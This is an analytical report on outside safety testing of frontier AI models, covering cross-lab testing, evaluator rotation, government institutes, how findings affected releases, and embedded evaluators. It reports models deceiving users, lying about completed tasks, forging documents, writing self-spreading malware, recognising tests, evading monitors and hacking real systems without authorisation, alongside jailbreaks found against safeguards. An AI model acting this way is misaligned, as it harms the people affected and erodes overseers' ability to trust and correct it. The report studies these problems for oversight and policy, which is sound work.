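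The exchange was useful research, but it couldn't have informed a release decision, because every model in it was already public. GPT-5 wasn't included.

### The second exchange that didn't happen

TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's API access, claiming that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's ban on using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

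The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to a formal agreement that year. According to a Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones. Each company would also have promised not to keep the other's data.

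Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons" after starting work on contracts. He relies on second-hand coverage, and his explanations for the failure are informed guesses. Neither company has published a second exchange.

Even if they had signed, the deal would have repeated the main weakness of the 2025 exercise by excluding unreleased models. The promise not to keep data could also have prevented testers from going back to check a disputed result, if its wording required them to delete their transcripts.

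Musk wants rivals to test models before release. In July 2026 he suggested that the leading companies hold a call about safety every few weeks and review each other's models, with government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He added details in September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference (李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*). Before a launch, each company would give its competitors API access to the new model so that they could run their own safety tests. Musk argued that developers stop noticing their own mistakes, as authors do when they proofread their own books, and may train models to pass familiar tests without making them safer.

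Musk also suggested publishing the test tools so that more companies could use them. That would conflict with his point about familiar tests, because developers could train on anything made public. Developers could instead publish the software that runs the tests and keep the questions and attacks private.

### What rivals know and what they want

Rival developers are among the few organisations that can match a frontier company's skill and computing power. They have seen similar failures in their own models and know which training methods tend to cause them. They also have many private tests that the company being evaluated has never trained on. A small non-profit would need years and a lot of money to build the same resources.

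Commercial interests could distort the results when rival developers test each other's models. A company might exaggerate a flaw to win customers or delay a competing product. Two companies might also test each other leniently, since each knows the other will test its model. Publishing the results makes exaggeration risky, because the other company can rerun the test. Leniency is harder to detect, because nobody else sees which tests a company decided not to run.

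Rivals may also share blind spots. They hire from the same small pool of researchers, train models in similar ways and use AI graders to score many of their tests. Cross-testing brings in private tests and strong technical skills, but it may do little to correct assumptions common across the industry.

Secrecy is a more immediate obstacle. Someone who tests a model before release learns what it can do and how its safeguards fail, which is commercially valuable even if the tester never sees the weights. The tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation. Musk thinks companies could catch this by auditing the logs. But full logs would also show the developer its rival's private tests, and the tester's staff would still know what they had learned.

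A neutral organisation could reduce both problems. The rival would give its tests to a government institute or a non-profit, which would run them on the model and report any failures to the developer. The rival wouldn't get the model, and the developer wouldn't see all the tests. The neutral testers would need permission to adapt the tests, because a scenario built for Claude may not work properly on GPT.

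Legal liability could deter companies from taking part. If a rival documents a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, an injured customer can use that warning in court. Musk said the liability "would be enormous", and he is probably right that this would make a company reconsider the release. As Ehsan points out, the liability also gives the company's lawyers a reason to refuse the test. A legal requirement for every developer to accept such tests would remove the advantage of refusing.

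### Competition law

American competition law, mainly the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement to look for jailbreaks doesn't obviously do that. The legal risk is greater if companies share launch dates and unreleased features, or agree that none of them will release a model until the others approve it. Testing could then become a way for companies to control each other's products.

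The companies have reason to be cautious. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company wouldn't wait for one. The lawsuit concerns an alleged slowdown, not safety testing, but lawyers reviewing a cross-testing agreement would still have to consider how its terms might look in a similar case.

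*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. The exemption could protect a company that warns others about a new jailbreak, but it might not cover an agreement between companies to test each other's unreleased models. Companies planning such an agreement would want explicit wording.

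They could reduce the risk without a new law if testers reported only safety findings, kept them away from sales and product staff, and left each developer to make its own release decision. A system in which the largest companies approve each other's models could also shut out smaller competitors. Any developer should therefore be able to join on the same terms, and no company should lose customers merely because it can't afford to join.

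The same concern applies to a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would operate without government oversight. It could arrange cross-tests and standardise the software, but its founders would have to let outsiders help manage it if they wanted others to trust the results.

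### Would rotation help?

The best evidence on rotating evaluators comes from financial auditing. An auditor that keeps the same client for decades may become too friendly with its managers or stop questioning familiar assumptions. A new auditor comes without those assumptions but doesn't yet know where the problems are likely to be.

The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, though member states can allow extensions. The United States lets the firm stay but requires the lead audit partner to step aside after five years.

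The evidence for changing the whole audit firm is weak. Italy has required companies to do this since the 1970s. Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of Italian companies' audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the new auditor's term. New auditors also worked extra hours at first, presumably to learn about the client.

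Changing the partner looks more promising. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China made companies correct their accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The new partner may have noticed things the old one had missed, and the departing partner may have been more careful because a successor was about to look at the work.

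Both studies rely on indirect measures of audit quality, and accounts change much less from year to year than AI models do. Still, lost knowledge probably does more harm in AI evaluation than in auditing, because evaluators have to adapt their tests to each developer's models. A ten-year limit would be too long to matter, while changing evaluators at every release could leave each one with only a few weeks of experience.

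If a rotation rule forced METR to stop testing a developer's models for dangerous autonomy, the developer might have no equally capable replacement. If the developer chose the replacement, it could also use rotation to get rid of a critic without admitting it.

The American approach suits AI better for now, perhaps with a new lead assessor every two or three years and the same technical staff. When a developer does change organisations, the old and new evaluators could test one release together without seeing each other's results. This would preserve some knowledge and show how often each finds something the other missed. The contract should fix the date of the change to prevent retaliation.

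### Governments testing together

Government institutes can bring knowledge that companies and non-profits lack, including classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. They can also share the work of testing with each other. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Since then, they have often tested the same model separately, as they did with Claude Opus 4.5.

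The wider network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began in November 2024 and used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Best Practice* gives outside evaluators shared advice on automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. These tests are the easiest part of the work to standardise. *Best Practice* doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents, expert probing or a model's tendency to misbehave.

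Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they can also lead every institute to miss the same problems. The network's guide partly addresses this by advising evaluators to score all models' answers in the same way but let prompts differ when they want to see the best each model can do. Institutes could apply the same principle to joint red-teaming by agreeing on what counts as a successful attack and then searching for attacks separately.

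Joint testing also requires similar access. When Souly and colleagues at UK AISI compared three Claude models with GPT-5, they could read the full chain of thought only for the Claude models, so they might have missed signs of bad intentions in GPT-5 that they would have seen in Claude. Two institutes with unequal access to one model would likewise struggle to explain why their findings differed.

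### Who tests first

In September 2026 the American government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico story that Kelly cites. The request became public two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model to UK AISI.

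An American official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously stopped Britain's AISI from testing models such as GPT-5.5 before their release.

A government may have good reasons to test a model first. If the model can find serious weaknesses in American infrastructure, American officials may want to begin repairs before anyone else learns about them. But if a developer allows 15 working days for testing and the American institute takes the first ten, the British institute has only five left. Both could instead start on the same day and agree to share the most sensitive findings through secure channels.

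The request also showed that a panel's access can have a shared weakness. One government office could put AISI's early access to both OpenAI and Anthropic at risk, even though the companies had separate agreements. A developer that relied on AISI for a particular kind of test would have needed another evaluator ready to do it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and would let developers share unreleased models with AISI. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. AISI has since published results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. That fits the reported reversal, but AISI's access still depends on the companies cooperating and the American government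 allowing it.

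## What findings have changed

A developer can give testers good access, enough time and the right to publish, and still release the model as planned. The decision weight of a result is the degree to which it can delay, alter or stop a deployment. A result has no decision weight if the developer would have done the same thing whatever the testers reported, however sensitive the tests were.

A result can also have weight without any visible effect. Suppose a company would have postponed a launch after a bad report but receives a good one. The launch goes ahead on time, and outsiders can't tell this company from one that would have ignored the testers. Counting postponed launches therefore understates the influence of outside testing. It is more useful to look at what developers did after receiving bad news. There are four main outcomes:

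- a fix before release, when the developer repairs the model or its safeguards and then launches
- a changed safeguard, when the developer improves the protections on a product that is already public
- a changed release decision, when the developer delays, restricts or cancels the launch
- a published caveat with no action, when the problem appears in a report but the developer releases the model anyway

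### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot forged legal documents, tried to write self-spreading malware or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

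In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic replied that its own tests had shown much the same behaviour. It attributed this mainly to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful system prompts. Most of Apollo's scenarios used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so they were likely to expose this weakness. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It didn't think this was the sole cause, and it made several changes to the model's training. Early snapshots had almost always complied when a system prompt told them to deceive an app's users, but the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

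Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo had advised against deploying an early version of the model. Anthropic worked on the problem that Apollo had found, then released a different version.

The weak point is that Apollo didn't test the final model. Anthropic believed that the final model behaved roughly like others on the market, but it based this on similar scenarios of its own. It couldn't simply rerun Apollo's tests because Apollo hadn't shared their full details, as Anthropic (2025) disclosed in a later report on the risk of sabotage. Keeping the tests secret made Apollo's findings more independent, but it also meant that only Apollo could repeat the tests.

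Apollo's advice also covered use inside the company. Anthropic's staff did use a version of Opus 4 before its release. In the first week, an older Claude model reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 recorded runs, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. It isn't clear whether the staff used the snapshot that Apollo tested, or whether Apollo had given its advice by then.

It is also unclear how much Apollo's advice changed. Anthropic already knew about the problem and might have fixed it anyway. Apollo's report did at least make the problem harder to dismiss as a quirk of Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome recommendation. Fortune noted that OpenAI and Google had recently drawn criticism for late or missing reports on their models.

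### Fixes to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that check the model's answers. OpenAI also switched off account bans and some other protections so that AISI could test parts of the system separately. The two teams met about once a week.

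Over four rounds of testing and patching, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). By September AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers.

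This is the best evidence that outside testing can improve a safeguard, because the same team attacked it repeatedly as it changed. AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. But OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without AISI's special access, so the number of patches may overstate how much the work hindered criminals.

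The effect of other testers on ChatGPT Agent is less clear. Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk thresholds. Before the launch, OpenAI either patched each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it didn't publish how many it patched.

FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks on the same product and found three partial vulnerabilities. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. OpenAI published the warning but described no redesign in response. FAR.AI also found the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, which may have made a redesign seem less urgent.

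CAISI's work led OpenAI to change a safeguard in ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped CAISI understand the product's design, and it later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, which is possible for an ordinary software flaw but not for a tendency that requires retraining the model.

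### What happened in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April even though UK AISI had been unable to verify the fix for its universal jailbreak. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic was still limiting Claude Mythos, a model with similar cyber abilities, to a small group. The comparison shows that a restricted launch was possible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose one because of outside testers.

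Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI published these figures in the system card without reporting a fix there. The card also includes SecureBio's conclusion that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". SecureBio had not systematically tested whether the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks.

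Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber abilities, found that GPT-5.5 could solve 7 of its 11 long challenges, up from 5 for GPT-5.4. Irregular concluded that the model would significantly help novice and moderately skilled attackers. OpenAI was already treating the model as having "High" cyber capability under its safety framework, so the result supported that classification without changing it.

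Outside advice can also loosen safeguards. OpenAI asked a council of cybersecurity advisers where its safeguards might block legitimate defensive work. The advisers recommended leaving many kinds of authorised vulnerability research available to ordinary users and reserving the more sensitive work for verified defenders. OpenAI says this advice informed the design.

The clearest case of a changed release decision in 2026 was GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI didn't attribute the change to outside testers. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks after coming to believe that Astra met the "Critical" cyber threshold in its framework. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had also paused some training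 for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. When it launched Astra on 3 September, it planned to open the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first.

Outsiders' work on Astra's alignment had less visible influence. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* includes a summary of its tests on an almost finished version. Apollo had the model for three days and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

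OpenAI released Astra and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), described the model as better aligned than its predecessor. The same document reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, but this monitoring relies partly on that written reasoning.

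Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to add that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. This resembles Apollo's caution, though it isn't known whether Apollo prompted the change. On 28 September, when customers had already been using Astra for 25 days, UK AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on. OpenAI's tests and AISI's could both be accurate if they used different scenarios.

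SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to refuse some requests it should have refused. OpenAI corrected this in November, and SecureBio confirmed the change before the model launched.

Sometimes a finding changes the testing itself. In the July incident at AISI, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI documented 19 such actions. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, so their behaviour doesn't show what an ordinary customer would see. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August. OpenAI promised clearer procedures for reporting and escalating such incidents, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

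### Which condition made each finding possible

The table gives a best guess for each of the main cases, with the chief reason for doubt.

| Finding | Outcome | Condition that probably mattered most | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: deception in an early Claude Opus 4 | Fix before release | Expertise in scheming | Anthropic had already seen the problem |
| UK AISI: seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent's safeguards | Fix before release | Inside information, with time for repeated rounds | Skilled outsiders might have found the same attacks more slowly |
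| CAISI: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Changed safeguard | Expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents | Early access also taught CAISI about the design |
| UK AISI: universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 | Fix before release, but unverified | Expertise, since it took six hours | AISI had studied OpenAI's safeguards for months in 2025 |
| Apollo: test recognition in GPT-6 Astra | Published caveat | Access to the chain of thought | Astra might also have mentioned the test in its answers |
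| SecureBio: few refusals from an early GPT-6.2 Astra | Fix before release | Access with the filters off | The model's own refusals might have been measurable in other ways |

To separate the effects of access, information and time, researchers would need to give equally skilled teams the same model and vary only one of these conditions. Nobody has published such a comparison for a real release. Anthropic's 2025 exercise with a planted objective came closest. The team with only API access was the only one that failed, but the teams also differed in their members and methods.

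The record also leaves out many engagements. The public may never hear about testers' work if they found nothing, ran out of time or couldn't get permission to publish. Developers' own accounts are likely to favour problems they fixed quickly. The record could also miss the testers' greatest successes, because a company that abandoned a model after an unfavourable outside report might never publish a system card for it.

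### The charge of false reassurance

Critics argue that outside testing makes releases look safer without affecting the decision to go ahead. Most readers of a system card won't study the methods behind each result, and may take testing by a respected organisation as approval even if that organisation found serious problems or couldn't reach a conclusion.

The best evidence for this charge comes from models that companies released even though outside testers could not give an assurance. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and didn't consider its results for GPT-6 Astra substantial evidence, and AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. The companies did not wait for a better answer, so a satisfactory outside assessment was evidently not a condition of release.

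Apollo's list of its contributions to system cards has 18 entries from August 2024 to October 2026, and none of their summaries mentions a delayed or cancelled launch. This is weaker evidence, because the summaries cover what Apollo found, not how the companies responded.

The tests may also provide less assurance than their number suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT 5.5* that the model's tests were "all pretty thin" and that he wasn't confident they would detect new alignment problems or dangerous abilities. He relied more on people's overall experience of the model, which led him to think it was far enough from being dangerous.

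Developers reply that outside results are one part of the evidence for a decision. OpenAI says that outside results help protect it from confirming its own beliefs, and that its assessment of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for deployment included experts' ratings of how much the models could help a novice. A developer could add that a cancelled launch is the wrong measure of success, because if testers find a jailbreak and the company blocks it, there may be no reason left to cancel. A company that wanted only an endorsement would also be unlikely to publish Apollo's advice on Opus 4.

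This reply is convincing for safeguards, where the 2025 cases show real improvements. It is much less convincing when a result is inconclusive, because there is nothing to patch and the company must either wait or accept the uncertainty. The most important question is what a developer would do if testers found a serious problem that it couldn't fix by the launch date. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a company will sometimes wait because of its own findings, but there is no equally clear public case of a company waiting because of an outsider's findings.

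### What would give findings more weight

A company under pressure to launch can always find reasons to dismiss a particular result. That is harder if it agreed before testing what the result would mean. It might promise, for example, that if testers develop a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours, it won't launch until the same testers have spent 80 hours without finding another. The agreement should also cover inconclusive results. If a model recognises too many of the tests as tests, the company could extend the engagement or agree not to cite the results as evidence of safety.

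Current frameworks rarely make such clear promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many reserved the right to act "as appropriate". These scores measure written policy rather than practice, and aviation had decades to develop its standards. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so clearer commitments are already feasible.

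The Astra case suggests that thresholds can work. Because Astra met the Critical threshold, OpenAI had to have stronger safeguards, and it delayed the model while it built them. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had met it and later decided the new safeguards were sufficient. An outside tester's result would matter more if it could trigger the same process. Testers should also be free to raise dangers that no threshold covers, because nobody can list every failure in advance.

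The developer would respond to each finding in writing, recording whether it accepted the finding, what it changed, who made the decision and why. OpenAI did something similar after the outside review of gpt-oss, publishing which recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessments to produce recommendations that developers can act on. A full record for ChatGPT Agent would have shown how many of the 16 high-risk submissions led to patches, without revealing the attacks. Writing the responses would take some staff time, but far less than fixing the problems.

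Testers should be able to take a finding directly to the board if it crosses an agreed threshold or if they think the company's response is inadequate. They usually report to staff who work on the release and may be under pressure to meet its deadline. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto a launch. Most of the companies didn't describe an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Directors have commercial interests too, and few could judge a jailbreak themselves. But after receiving a written warning, they couldn't later claim that a manager had kept the finding from them.

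The contract should reserve time for the testers to examine the fix. For Opus 4, Apollo could have rerun its scenarios and reported whether the rate of deception had fallen. If a retest isn't possible before the planned launch, the company can delay the launch, restrict access until the testers have finished, or state plainly that nobody outside the company has confirmed the fix.

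## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In an embedded evaluation, testers work inside the AI company, usually in its offices and on its computers, and use some of the same systems as its researchers. They still belong to their own organisation and report their own conclusions. Testers who work from outside have to ask the company for every model, document and retest, and they usually lose their access when the engagement ends.

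*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this could work. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and has the same lead author as the scheme of access levels described earlier.

### What "employee-like access" could include

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The phrase is vague because employees of the same company see very different things. Someone in sales may never use an unreleased model, while a senior researcher may be able to inspect one halfway through training. Charnock and colleagues therefore compare evaluators with employees who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. For people in those jobs, access could include:

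- **Models in training.** Evaluators could see when a worrying tendency appears. During one part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. Evaluators who received only the finished model couldn't have watched this happen.
- **Code and training tasks.** These show what the training rewards. Evaluators could take a random sample of tasks and check whether a model can get a high score without doing the work.
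- **Logs.** These record what AI agents did inside the company, what the monitors flagged and how staff responded.
- **Internal messages and meetings.** These show how the company makes decisions, and whether staff follow its written procedures.
- **Unsupervised conversations with staff.** Engineers often know about problems that nobody has written down, and may speak more freely without a manager in the room.

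Messages and conversations are harder for a company to control than models or logs. A messaging channel may mix safety discussions with personal information and business plans, and an employee may mention a concern that management hasn't heard. A company could therefore share a lot of technical material but refuse access to messages and private conversations, and still call the arrangement employee-like.

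### Apollo's argument for working inside

Apollo Research published its case for embedded evaluators on 29 September 2026. Its main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal testing. Outsiders who tested only a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while the company is using it internally, often long before release.
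2. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model itself.
3. Models can recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.
4. Meaningful external testing therefore requires embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's.

In support of the first premise, Apollo suggests that a misaligned model might start running somewhere in the company without permission, or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Evaluators can test a model's behaviour earlier without working in the company's offices, because a developer can give them access to an unfinished checkpoint over the internet, as it would with a released model. Charnock and colleagues say that this is relatively cheap and needn't delay training. But evaluators who test a checkpoint remotely can't see what the model has already done with the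 company's own data and tools.

A developer could also object that its staff understand their training runs far better than outside evaluators could. Apollo Research concedes this, but replies that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models. An outside group can develop those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo acknowledges that this investment is justified only if such assessments become normal practice, since one cooperative developer would not provide enough work.

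The second premise covers questions such as whether the company monitors every place where it runs a model, and what staff do after an alert. Outsiders can study some of this without being embedded. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent four companies a detailed questionnaire and learned things that were not in their public documents. But a company can't report a weakness it doesn't know about. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside, it found a flaw that an honest questionnaire response could have missed, and that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

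The third premise supports embedding the least, because a model can recognise a test wherever the evaluators sit. Better tools for studying the model's internals would help, but a company could provide many of them remotely, as Apollo Research proposed in May. Embedded evaluators do gain access to records of real work rather than staged tests, but most of those records will show routine tasks in which even a misaligned model would have little reason to misbehave. A model may also behave well because it knows the company is watching. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that awareness of oversight, like awareness of tests, affects models' behaviour.

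The three premises show that testing the final checkpoint isn't enough, but not that evaluators always need to be embedded, since companies could fix some of the problems by giving them earlier and deeper remote access. The case for embedding is strongest when evaluators want to know whether a company's safeguards work in its own systems.

### From two pilots to public promises

METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026 was the first embedded evaluation of a frontier developer. METR and Redwood Research carried out the second at OpenAI in July and August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

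The OpenAI investigation was meant to last two days. After the investigators had written early drafts of their report, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so that they could ask questions and address gaps in the data. They still couldn't run the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

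In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slowing frontier development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Anthropic could redact some kinds of sensitive information, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable.

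OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is weaker than a commitment to admit evaluators. The open letter on evaluators' independence, described earlier, cites a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as one of the calls for embedding evaluators.

OpenAI later made commitments under the White House Accord, and said it was living up to them when it announced its four embedded assessors in November. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise, which he considers much stronger. OpenAI could therefore have met its commitments under the Accord without keeping Altman's promise.

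### GovAI's seven design questions

A company and an evaluator have to settle many details before the evaluator starts work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues group these details into seven questions. The researchers focus on risks from AI that developers use in their own research and operations, but apply most of the questions to embedded evaluations in general.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
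|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; alignment of models | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Use of systems; contact with staff; documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable staff and reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period; flexible period; continuously | Continuously |
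| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the evaluation happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights for the developer |
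| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody formally; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually a government body if other routes fail |

The most demanding recommendation is that evaluators stay continuously. The main argument is that companies keep changing their models, tools and permissions, so a conclusion from March may no longer hold in May. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a fix works and start investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract. If there aren't enough evaluators, Charnock and colleagues would accept flexible periods as a temporary measure.

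Placing evaluators inside AI companies has precedents in other industries where inspectors have a permanent place. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the main bank regulator has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. A meat plant can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there.

These examples show that permanent inspection is practical, but the inspectors in them have legal authority. A meat plant has to stop production if its inspector leaves, while Anthropic can carry on training its models if METR leaves. A voluntary evaluator can find and publish problems, but the company decides whether to fix them and whether to invite the evaluator back.

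Continuous evaluation would also need many more people. If five companies each hosted a team of six, that work alone would require 30 full-time staff. Some evaluators would have to take people away from testing models before release.

When evaluators can't stay continuously, the timing of their visits matters. A company that chooses the dates may invite them when it expects good results. If visits follow a fixed schedule, staff have time to tidy their documents beforehand. Evaluators could come after a serious incident or a large jump in capability, but often only the company would know when this had happened. Unannounced visits avoid these problems, but the company would have to vet the evaluators and prepare their equipment in advance. The best temporary arrangement would probably combine regular visits with extra ones after major changes.

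Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the evaluation had taken place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part. But readers could wrongly conclude from the bare announcement that the evaluators had found nothing worrying, when the company might have blocked the report because it was damaging. It is much better to let evaluators keep editorial control and developers redact only sensitive information, as the paper finally recommends.

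### What companies risk

Any outside tester could take a company's secrets to a rival, but embedded evaluators may also learn some by accident, such as by overhearing a conversation about a new training method. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, checking what they take out of the building and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some ways pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

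Embedding also has the security advantages of on-site work described earlier, which make it easier for a company to share training data or a model's internals.

Legal risk is harder to remove. Once an evaluator has written down a problem, a court may be able to demand the document. A federal court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that avoids evaluators creates fewer such documents, so a voluntary system can put careful companies at a disadvantage.

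Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, since evaluations are meant to find problems. They argue that finding them early can save money. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an evaluation that prevented another such incident could easily pay for itself.

The law is also beginning to reduce what companies gain by refusing outside scrutiny. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety framework requirements. An auditor could do this without working inside the company, but a company that already hosts evaluators might find the audit easier.

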